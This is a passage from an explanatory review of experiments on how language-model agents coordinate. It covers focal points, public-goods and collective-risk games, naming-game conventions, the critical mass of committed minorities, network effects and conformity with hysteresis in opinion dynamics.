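In the weakest-link game, 10 would be hard to miss because it is the best-paid choice, the top of the scale and the number that the prompt recommends. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out to everyone a focal point, and argued that people use focal points to coordinate when they cannot work out what to choose from the payoffs alone. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. If they chose at random, they would match 1 per cent of the time. Real people match far more often, because many of them say 1, 50 or 100.

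Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to groups of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions for each city. The three kinds of instruction were to pick any option, to guess what another person would pick, and to try to match another person. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random answers score 1. With five options, if 60 per cent of answers go to one option and 10 per cent to each of the others, the chance of a match is 0.4 and the score is 2.

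When the instruction was just to pick, the models matched each other more often than people did. When the aim was to guess or to match, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham questions. So the models' similarity helps them match even when they aren't trying to, but people gain more from trying. Models from the same family matched especially well because their answers varied less.

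Aharon and colleagues ran two open models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, at low, medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes led to worse results. In the logs, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an increasingly elaborate argument and then used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in the list. If each agent sees the options in its own random order, that rule works no better than chance. With five options, two agents that both follow it match one time in five.

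Changing the prompt did more. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to people raised their scores to the human level or above in both sets. Asking for the option that stands out most to people had little effect, as did a prompt that listed several ways an option can stand out. On the Nottingham questions, the models had leaned towards options that were central in some way, while people drew on a wider range of cues. Models apparently need a better idea of what others find obvious, which longer reasoning does not give them.

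A second task added some conflict of interest. Two players divided discs on a board, each saying who should get which disc. If they agreed, the chosen player received the disc's value, and if they disagreed, both lost a fifth of it. The models played against the recorded choices of university students. With the plain prompt, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B each earned about 28.5 on average, but the student's side earned 32 with the larger model and only 19 with the smaller. The larger model thus left its partner much better off without earning less itself. The reasoning setting again made little difference, with joint earnings of 53 at low, 55 at medium and 54 at high.

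### Paying before anything returns

In all these games, groups earn a reward as soon as they coordinate, but many joint projects cost money for a long time before they return any. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* models this with a Phase-Transition Public Goods Game, in which contributions return nothing until the group has built up enough to enter a profitable stage.

Suppose four agents can each contribute 5 units a round to a project that starts producing returns once it has received 100. If all four contribute, they finish in five rounds. If one holds back and the others carry on, they finish in seven. The agent that holds back saves 25 units but loses two rounds of returns, so it gains overall if its share of the returns is less than 12.5 units per round. But if every agent makes this calculation, nobody contributes and the project never starts. A single agent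 would need twenty rounds to finish it. Agents may end up in this deadlock because they hope the others will do the work or because they fear the others won't.

The experiment compared two small models. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B, which the study treats as the stronger reasoner, drifted into free-riding and stagnated, while groups of Llama3-8B reached the profitable stage. The study attributes the difference to Llama's "fuzzy altruistic intuitions" and presents Qwen's failure as a weakness of highly rational agents. Two models are thin evidence for that conclusion, especially since they also differ in their training data and in how their developers taught them to follow instructions. Still, the result matches part of Kumar and colleagues' finding, that a model can get a group to a good outcome simply because its usual answer is generous.

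In the experiment, messages with precise numerical commitments raised cooperation substantially and made it more stable, while slogans about working together achieved little. Unlike a slogan, a promise to contribute 5 units is something the other agents can check after the round, and they can add up all the promises to see whether the project will finish in time. External incentive schemes could be ineffective during the construction phase, when resources were scarce.

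Mixed groups were more likely to get past the deadlock. In the example, two agents that always pay would finish the project in ten rounds even if the other two paid nothing, so a group needs only a few such agents to get started. Once the returns begin, the others may also find it worthwhile to pay. This would explain why adding Llama to a group of Qwen agents helps, but not why a mixed group would do better than an all-Llama group, which would need another explanation.

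All groups in this game start with nothing built, which is a poor position, but the agents have not yet seen one another refuse to pay. Getting through the deadlock therefore means partly escaping a bad equilibrium and partly avoiding one.

### A shared target and a possible disaster

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that agents starting afresh can succeed out of habit. In its game, six agents start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every agent contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool and then sees what the others contributed. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose everything with probability *p*. An equal share of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

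An agent that pays its share in a successful group keeps 20. If nobody pays, each agent can expect 40(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.9, that is 4, so the group does better by reaching the target. When *p* is 0.1, it is 36, so the group does better by ignoring the target. The two payoffs are equal at *p* = 0.5. Nobody paying is an equilibrium at every level of risk, because one agent has only 40 units and cannot reach the target alone. When *p* is above 0.5, this equilibrium is worse than the one in which every agent pays its share, as in the stag hunt.

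Huynh and colleagues tested five commercial models in groups of six copies, with ten games at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. An ideal group would average 25.5 units per agent over all these games.

| Model | Games that reached the target | Average expected earnings | Units paid at zero risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 | 20.9 |
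| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 | 37.4 |

Human groups playing by the same rules had reached the target in half of their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent. The models' payments hardly differed between these two risk levels. All except Grok 4.20 paid about an equal share at every positive risk level, and Grok 4.20 paid far more. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, although they had nothing to protect.

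Someone very averse to risk might reasonably pay 20 units to remove a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, but risk aversion cannot explain paying when there is no risk. The wording, which described a "climate account" and hinted at an equal split, does not fully explain it either. No model paid less without the hint, and most still paid at zero risk when the wording was neutral. When told that only their own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk, but still paid about 20 units at 10 per cent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk (7.7 units) to paying an equal share at high risk.

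When Huynh and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 in a separate question which strategy earns more, the models usually gave the right answer for the level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed as the risk changed.

Habits also explain the failures. Copies of Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 units each for nine rounds, which brought the pool to 108, but almost all paid nothing in the last round, leaving the pool short of its target. At 90 per cent risk, each then had a one in ten chance of keeping its remaining 22 units, worth 2.2 on average. If they had never paid, they could have expected 4. Grok 4.20 instead kept paying after the pool was full.

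When agents split the target equally, the group misses it if one of them stops contributing early. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target on their own, but with one Qwen3-235B agent they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 contribute slightly more than they need to, so they could make up the shortfall. Adding a single Grok 4.20 agent to five Qwen3-235B agents was enough for the group to reach the target in most games. The make-up of the group mattered, as it did in the Phase-Transition game, and an agent that contributed more than necessary helped protect the group against a partner that stopped early.

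### When agents copy whoever earns most

Companies tend to keep the agents that earn most and replace the others. Huynh and colleagues used the earnings from their games to calculate which models would spread under this kind of selection. In their calculation, an agent compares itself with another chosen at random. The more the other agent earns, the more likely the first is to adopt its model.

Within a group, the agent that pays least always earns most, provided there is some chance of keeping the money. Suppose the risk is 90 per cent and five agents pay their full 20 units, but the sixth pays only 18. The pool reaches 118, 2 units short of the target, so the five can expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth 2.2. If the sixth had paid in full, each agent would have kept 20. The others still copy it because it earns more than they do.

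When the whole population was a single group of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B. At 90 per cent risk, the groups that selection produced reached the target in 47 per cent of games. Filling the group with one of the five models chosen at random would have given 76 per cent. In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. Agents in successful groups earn about 20, so earnings of 2.2 no longer look worth copying. The switch happened once the population had seven or eight members.

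This result is a calculation from measured earnings, and no agent in the experiment switched models. The winners also changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues left out one of the candidates. But the result shows how a population could leave a good starting state without any agent reasoning that it should defect. An operator who ranks agents only against their own teammates would reward the ones that hold back.

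### After a bad start

The successes in these experiments show agents avoiding a bad equilibrium. None of the experiments tested whether agents could escape one after a history of low effort. A group of copies that all choose 10 or pay 2 in the first round never sees a reason to stop, so its behavior is little evidence of what the same copies would do after five rounds of zeros. Among people, early play can determine which equilibrium a group ends up in, which Liu and colleagues call path dependence. Language models may or may not share this pattern.

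Some evidence suggests that models keep trying for a while when others don't contribute. Huynh and colleagues also placed one model among five programs that never contributed anything. If the model contributes 2 units a round, the group can no longer reach 120 after six rounds. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 13.6 units on average while success was still possible and almost nothing afterwards, so it seems to have kept contributing its usual share until the target was out of reach. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 7.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna 8.5. If all six agents were this persistent, a few bad rounds might not trap them.

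Affonso's results from social dilemmas suggest the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round, but in only 4.5 per cent of rounds after the other player had defected. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after a defection in only 0.3 per cent of rounds. Suppose two copies of a model have just defected against each other, and each responds only to the other's last move, at the rates Affonso measured. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 would need about 50 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, and two copies of Gemini 3 Flash about 10,000. The example shows that a model can cooperate reliably at the start and still be very poor at restoring cooperation after it breaks down. However, the rates come from games in which defecting against a defector makes sense, so the same models may be more forgiving in a stag hunt.

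Even persistence may not be enough to recover from a bad start. If six agents have paid nothing for the first five rounds of the collective-risk game, they can reach the target of 120 only if every one of them pays the maximum of 4 in all five remaining rounds. At 90 per cent risk this is well worth doing, since each agent pays 20 units in total, the same as an equal share from the start. Agents that went back to their usual 2 would collect only 60.

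## How do AI agents settle on a convention, and how large a minority overturns it?

Some problems have several solutions that are equally good as long as everyone picks the same one. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right. The solution a group settles on is a convention. Researchers use the naming game, the same game in which Centola's human groups switched names, to study how language-model agents form conventions. The game also allows a fair test of whether a group can leave an established convention, because an experimenter can start the group in full agreement and then add a committed minority.

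### How a group agrees on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 copies of one model. Each encounter works as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. The program shuffles the list separately for each agent.
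3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Both agents see the result, and the program adds it to the history in their prompts, which covers only their last five encounters.

The prompt describes a game between two players and does not mention that the partner changes or that a larger group exists.

An agent that chooses the same letter as a share *x* of its partners earns 100*x* − 50(1 − *x*), or 150*x* − 50, points on average, so its best choice is the most common letter. The game has ten equilibria in which everyone chooses the same letter, and in each of them every agent earns 100 points per encounter. Agents that choose at random match one time in ten and lose 35 points per encounter on average, so they would do much better under any convention.

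Groups of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents each agreed on a single letter within about 15 rounds, and groups of the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from 26 letters. The agents mostly kept their letter after a match and changed it after a mismatch. With only two letters to choose from, Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a first match and changed it 97.3 per cent of the time after a first mismatch. Once a letter gets slightly ahead, it produces more matches, so more agents keep it and its lead grows.

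### Leanings that appear only in groups

In the experiments, some letters won far more often than others, even when single agents had no measurable preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in Llama 3.1 with the letters Q and M. Agents with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half. Choices were still balanced overall after one encounter, but a bias appeared at the third choice.

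Agents that first played M and saw Q, then played Q and saw M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q equally often, but these agents chose it only 45.1 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely two-encounter histories, the chance of choosing M was 56.3 per cent. Later agents met M more often, which strengthened its lead. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the letter that tends to win the strong convention and the other the weak convention. "Strong" means only that the group drifts towards that letter, since agents earn the same with either one.

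*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, measured these leanings in much larger groups. Querying a language model for every choice of 10,000 agents would cost too much, so the team extracted each model's choice probabilities in advance. Each of the two agents in an encounter can choose either of two words, so an encounter has four possible results. An agent that remembers up to five encounters has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible histories. The team prompted the model with each history, rescaled the probabilities it assigned to the two words to add up to one, and recorded them in a table. In the simulation, each agent looks up its history in the table and chooses at random with the listed probabilities. The table can replace the model because the model's choice probabilities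 depend only on the prompt. The results closely matched those of groups that queried the models directly.

The team tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction changed the preferences of single agents in three ways:

- **It strengthened them.** Groups chose the word that single agents favoured, but much more consistently.
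- **It created them.** Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that leaned towards "African".
- **It reversed them.** Single copies of Llama 3.1 favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

Testing one agent is a poor way to predict what a group will do. When choosing between "her" and "his", single copies of the four models behaved almost identically, yet groups of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

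Larger groups were also more predictable. With GPT-4o, "African" won in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with a hundred and practically all with a thousand. A few lucky matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out as the group grows. The size above which the same word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The exceptions were two word pairs for which large groups of Llama 3.1 agents never fully agreed on either word.

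To explain this, Flint and colleagues calculated what happens in an infinitely large group. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with history *k*, it changes at the rate

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that an agent with history *i* has history *k* after meeting an agent with history *j*. The first term counts agents whose history has just changed from *k* to something else, and the sum counts those that have just arrived at *k*. Full agreement on either word is a state in which nothing changes. Agreement on the strong word was usually stable. Agreement on the weak word was unstable in some cases and stable in others. If it is unstable, a few stray choices are enough to start the group moving away, and it needs no outside help to leave. If it is stable, the group returns to it after small disturbances, even though a group starting afresh would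 have chosen the other word.

### Adding agents that never switch

To test how stable a convention is, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups in which every agent remembered only successful encounters with the same letter. They then added a committed minority that always chose the other letter. For most models, they defined the critical mass as the smallest share of committed agents that switched the whole group to the other letter within 30 rounds.

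The critical mass ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 70B to 67 per cent for Llama 2 70B. Overturning the strong convention took more committed agents than overturning the weak one. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak convention even without committed agents. The critical mass was about 25 per cent in the best-known human experiment. In the simple model in which agents copy the majority of their last five partners, it is about 17 per cent whichever name is the convention. The models' own biases evidently matter a great deal. The 2 per cent figure is not fully comparable with the others, though, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters, and a shorter memory should make a convention easier to overturn.

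Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used a set of tests called SILICA to measure critical masses for a wider range of models. The twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Groups again had 24 agents, each with ten names to choose from and a memory of five encounters. The committed minority made up 10 to 40 per cent of the group.

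| Smallest tested minority that prevailed in at least half of runs | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 mini |
| None up to 40% | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |
| No convention formed | Qwen1.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Not tested | R1-Distill 7B |

Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for seven of the twelve models. It was 20 per cent for two of them and 30 per cent or more for the other five. He notes that none of these estimates falls inside the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. The difference means little for the two models at 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of a group of 24 rounds to five agents, which is 20.8 per cent. The other results suggest that many small models are harder to move away from a convention than people are.

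In one run with Qwen3-32B, six committed agents converted the other eighteen in 162 encounters, or about 13 per agent. Each mismatch with a committed agent gave an ordinary agent a reason to change, while the committed agents never changed.

These figures depend on the prompt as well as the model. Llama 3.1 8B never formed a convention under SILICA's standard instructions but always did when Bin Tareaf told the agents to be self-interested. A critical mass measured under one set of instructions may therefore not apply under another.

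### Who meets whom

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Companies usually restrict which agents can interact, for instance by having many report to one coordinator. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) applies the choice probabilities from the earlier study to networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

Most groups still agreed, but usually more slowly. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, QwQ groups took up to twelve times as long as when they mixed freely. The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs under every condition. In one of the exceptions, GPT-4o groups that mixed freely nearly always chose "she" over "he", but the largest groups with four neighbours per agent always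 chose "he".

A sparse network could also produce agreement where a fully connected one had failed. Large groups of Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other, but they agreed in every run when each agent had four fixed neighbours. The effect vanished when the simulation reshuffled the neighbours before every encounter, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

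The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on their position in the network. Passaro and colleagues tested this in groups of 10,000 agents, including a network in which about half the agents had four or five links and a few had up to a hundred. The median critical mass was 3 per cent when the committed agents had the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when their positions were random, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest links.

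These three figures are closer than they look, because agents with more links take part in more encounters. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they fill about 16 per cent of the places in all two-agent encounters. The 35 per cent of agents with the fewest links also fill about 16 per cent. The minority's share of encounters therefore seems to matter much more than its share of the group's members. A coordinator that takes part in every exchange could change a group's convention almost by itself.

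With committed agents placed at random, the median critical masses were as follows.

| Model | Strong word in place, free mixing | Strong word in place, four neighbours | Weak word in place, free mixing | Weak word in place, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

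Conventions among GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents were easier to overturn in the sparse network than when agents mixed freely, so tests with free mixing would overstate how stable these conventions are in sparse networks. Llama 3.1's strong conventions were harder to overturn in the sparse network.

Some results were far from the medians. Some Llama 3.1 conventions, which the table omits, collapsed without any committed agents. In 27 of the conditions that Passaro and colleagues tested, at least 95 per cent of the agents had to be committed before the convention gave way. In seven of these, every agent had to be committed, and in all seven the simulation had placed committed agents in the positions with the fewest links first.

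### Groups that stop halfway

A group can also get stuck with several local conventions. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the naming game with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, each linked to three others. They varied how many encounters the agents remembered. In networks with tight clusters, about nine in ten encounters eventually succeeded, but different clusters often kept different letters.

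This can be a bad equilibrium, because no agent at the border between clusters can gain by switching alone. Suppose an agent has two neighbours that use A and one that uses B, and meets each equally often. It earns an average of 50 points per encounter by using A and nothing by using B, so it stays with A. If everyone used the same letter, it would earn 100. Agents deep inside a cluster already earn 100 and would lose nothing once the whole group had switched.

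Longer memory made this worse. With a memory of two encounters, agents in the less clustered networks matched 99.6 per cent of the time by the end of a run, but with a memory of ten they matched only 85.2 per cent. The clustered networks with a memory of ten settled quickly, after about 190 encounters, but with several letters still in use. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that agents with a longer history still see old, conflicting encounters. This fits the expectation that such agents are harder to shift to a new convention, although the experiment did not include committed agents.

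Some randomness may help a group out of such a deadlock. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In their version of the game, one agent proposes a word and the language model decides whether the listener accepts it. If the listener accepts, both agents drop all their other words. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agreed more slowly at higher temperatures. Groups of Phi-3 14B agreed faster, and at the lowest temperature they had still not agreed after 175,000 encounters. De Nobili and colleagues point out that when only two or three words are left, a rare mistaken acceptance can tip the group towards one of them. In economic theory, similar chance mistakes let groups leave an equilibrium.

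The wording of the question may explain part of the Phi-3 result. The prompt asked whether to add the proposed word to the listener's list, so a model could sensibly answer no if the word was already there. The program counted that answer as a failure to agree. De Nobili and colleagues did not test other wordings, though they acknowledge that different wording could change the acceptance rates.

### Do the agents only repeat what they have read?

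Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of the naming game, or at least of similar games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents of Flint Ashery and colleagues may simply have reproduced known results. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled anything in social science, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that agreement among such agents looks the same whether the agents work it out together or repeat what was in their training data.

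They also object that the original program shortened an agent's list of names after a match, which would automatically make later matches more likely. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this rule is a standard part of the game and affects only the pair that has just met. Different pairs settle on different names at first, and the group would never agree if every pair kept its own. The later experiment by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also weakens the objection. Their agents could choose from all ten letters every time, and the typical run still narrowed to three letters or fewer within about 200 encounters.

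In answer to the main objection, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they asked thought it was playing against a single opponent. A model that believes this is not following a script about how whole populations converge. They add that a memorised script would not lead a group to abandon an established letter for the one a committed minority uses, or to leave a weak convention unprompted.

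These replies make it unlikely that the agents had memorised the outcome, but they are weaker evidence against the agents having memorised a strategy. A model that had learned from its training data to copy its partners' recent choices would follow the majority at first and a persistent minority later. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that this rule described their agents' choices better than one based on the agents' own past rewards. However, Llama 3.1 could not have learned from a textbook to favour M over Q after certain histories, so the collective biases need another explanation. The source of the strategy also matters mainly to researchers who want to use the agents as stand-ins for people, since operators need to know what the agents will do regardless of how they learned it.

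Bin Tareaf's experiments showed that agents can agree without negotiating, simply by choosing the first name on a list. In SILICA's original version, six models formed a convention after 50 encounters, the earliest the program could detect one. For the five models whose records he kept, agents matched in all of the first twenty encounters, always on the first name. Every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, so they needed no history to agree.

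He then gave each agent its own shuffled list. The five models still agreed, but needed 75 to 129 encounters. Gemma 2 needed 250 encounters instead of 130, and Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. Part of the original speed therefore came from the fixed order. Even with shuffled lists, every model that agreed did so faster than simple simulated agents, which typically needed 2,076 encounters. Bin Tareaf attributes the remaining advantage to a shared preference for certain names, which works like a focal point.

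The fixed order was a flaw in SILICA's set-up, but Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start. A shared favourite cannot fully explain their results either, because some of their models showed no preference on the first choice. Gemini 2.0 Flash also showed no first-choice preference in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, where 2,000 first choices were spread almost evenly over the ten letters. Without a common favourite that would let them agree at once, these agents must have reached agreement through their encounters.

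### A better convention or only a different one

In the experiments with committed minorities, agents earned the same payoff whether they agreed on the old name or the new one, so a group that moved from Q to M was no better off. The results show that a minority can change a group's established convention, but not whether it can move a group out of a bad equilibrium. Flint Ashery and colleagues list unequal payoffs as a subject for future work.

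A new name that earns more than the old one should be much easier to introduce than one that earns the same. Suppose a match on the new name earns 200 points, a match on the old name earns 100, and a mismatch loses 50. If a share *x* of partners use the new name, choosing it earns 250*x* − 50 on average, and choosing the old one earns 100 − 150*x*. The new name is then the better choice once *x* is above 37.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when both names earn the same. An agent that judges by its last five partners would switch when two of them had used the new name, instead of three. In the simple model of a large population, this cuts the critical mass from about 17 per cent to about 3 per cent. A minority trying to restore the old name would need about 40 per cent.

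Language-model agents may not respond to the payoffs this strongly. In the collective-risk game, most models contributed about the same amount whether or not contributing made sense. Their leanings toward particular names could also outweigh the extra reward. A small minority might fail to switch the group to the higher-reward name if that name were the weak one, while the group might switch without a minority if it were the strong one. An experimenter could separate the effect of the reward from that of the leanings by raising the reward for one name in the prompt, starting the group on the other, then repeating the test with the names swapped.

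The nearest evidence comes from other games. The single Grok 4.20 agent helped Qwen3-235B groups reach their target, but those groups were starting afresh. The employees who helped lead firms out of zero effort did so right after the bonus rose. The divided groups in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment would allow a more direct test, because their agents would earn more if they all used the same letter. A few committed agents at the borders between clusters might be enough to unite them.

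## Does a group recover once the pressure that moved it ends?

In the naming-game experiments, the committed agents stayed in the group until the end of the run, so the experiments did not test what happens after such agents leave, for instance when an operator removes a faulty one. Two experiments from 2026 tested this and had opposite results. In one, many groups stayed on the side that temporary members had pushed them to, while in the other, the group's average behaviour drifted back. The difference seems to be mainly due to how strongly each agent responds to the others.

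### Conformity against an agent's own leaning

De Marzo and colleagues tested their groups of 50 agents with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as gun control versus gun rights and cats versus dogs. An agent's prompt lists the other agents' positions but not the agent's own current position or any history, so only the others' answers can keep the agent from switching.

Let *m* be the margin between the two sides, which is the share of agents on the first side minus the share on the second. It runs from −1 to 1, and an even split is 0. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent picks the first side closely followed

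P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent answers at random, and at high values it nearly always joins the majority. The number *h* measures the agent's own bias, and it is positive if the agent leans towards the first side. An agent with *h* = 0.2 is equally likely to pick either side when the margin is −0.2, which means that 60 per cent of the others are on the side it disfavours.

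With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent picks its favoured side 69 per cent of the time when it sees an even split, but 6 per cent of the time when 95 per cent of the others are on the opposite side.

### When a disfavoured state survives

Suppose every agent answers once while the margin is *m*. On average, the new margin is then 2P(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh(β(*m* + *h*)). The group stays where it is if

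*m* = tanh(β(*m* + *h*)).

A solution is stable only if a small disturbance shrinks with each round of answers. This requires the slope of the right-hand side with respect to *m* at the solution, β(1 − *m*²), to be below 1.

Take *h* as positive, so that agents favour the first side. If the bias is weak and conformity strong, the equation has three solutions: a stable one on the favoured side, a stable one on the disfavoured side, and an unstable one between them that divides their basins of attraction. As *h* grows, the dividing point moves towards the disfavoured state until the two merge and disappear. At that moment the slope is exactly 1, so β(1 − *m*²) = 1 and *m* = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this value into the equation and solving for *h* gives the largest bias at which a group can still be trapped:

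*h*_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The formula applies only when β is above 1. At lower values the slope is below 1 everywhere and no group can be trapped. The limit rises with conformity, from 0.14 at β = 1.5 to 0.43 at β = 3. The same boundary appears in the physics of magnets, where each atom tends to align with the others and an outside field favours one direction.

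For β = 2, √(1 − 1/β) is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so *h*_c is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. With *h* = 0.2, the disfavoured state is at *m* = −0.87, with about 94 per cent of the agents on the disfavoured side. The dividing point is at *m* = −0.43, or about 72 per cent. If more agents than that are on the disfavoured side, the group drifts towards 94 per cent. Otherwise, it returns to its favoured side.

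With *h* = 0.3 the disfavoured state no longer exists, but the return can be slow. A group that starts with 95 per cent on the disfavoured side almost stalls on the way back and needs about ten answers per agent to reach an even split. If an experiment stopped after five answers per agent, this group could look trapped.

### How many opinion pairs can trap a group

De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and *h* for each model and pair, then checked which pairs fell below the boundary. More than 60 per cent of pairs did for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B conformed less, and fewer of their pairs could trap a group. The researchers then tested the boundary directly, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair, with 95 per cent of the agents starting on the disfavoured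 side. Groups mostly stayed on that side when their pair was below the boundary and mostly returned to the favoured side when it was above.

These percentages depend on the list of pairs and on the prompt. All five wordings of the prompt produced the S-shaped curve, but β and *h* shifted enough that some pairs could trap a group under one wording but not another. The experimenters also switched reasoning off, or set it to the minimum, in the models that offered it. Reasoning might weaken or strengthen conformity, and this experiment doesn't show which.

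Larger groups seemed no less likely to get trapped. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while bias tended to shrink. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which tested older models, had found that conformity usually weakened in larger groups. In the newer study, the larger model in each of three families also tended to conform more than the smaller one, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. If that pattern continues, more capable models will be easier to trap unless their biases also grow.

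### Adding stubborn agents and taking them away

To test recovery, De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents that always gave the same answer, then later removed them. On gender self-identification versus biological sex classification, 35 stubborn agents moved 50 ordinary copies of Gemma 3 27B to the side those copies had disfavoured, and the copies stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents also moved the group, but it returned to its original side after they were removed.

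This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. In a second test, the experimenters started with 30 stubborn agents on one side, reduced the number step by step to zero, built it up to 30 on the other side, and then reversed the steps. With the same number of stubborn agents present, the group could be on either side, depending on which side it had been on before. Some of this difference may be because the group had too little time to respond. It made only 75 updates at each step after the first. If an update means one agent's answer, as it does in the basic experiment, each agent answered only once or twice on average before the next change. The test in which the stubborn agents left for good doesn't have this problem.

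The theory also predicts how many stubborn agents it takes to move a group in each direction, and the observed numbers clustered around the predictions. For 50 ordinary agents with β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, it takes about 20 stubborn agents to push the group to the disfavoured side, but only three to bring it back. With a weaker bias of *h* = 0.1, it takes about 15 to push it over and six to bring it back. So even where a group cannot recover by itself, an operator who knows which side its members favour may need to add only a few stubborn agents temporarily.

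### A group that returned to its old average

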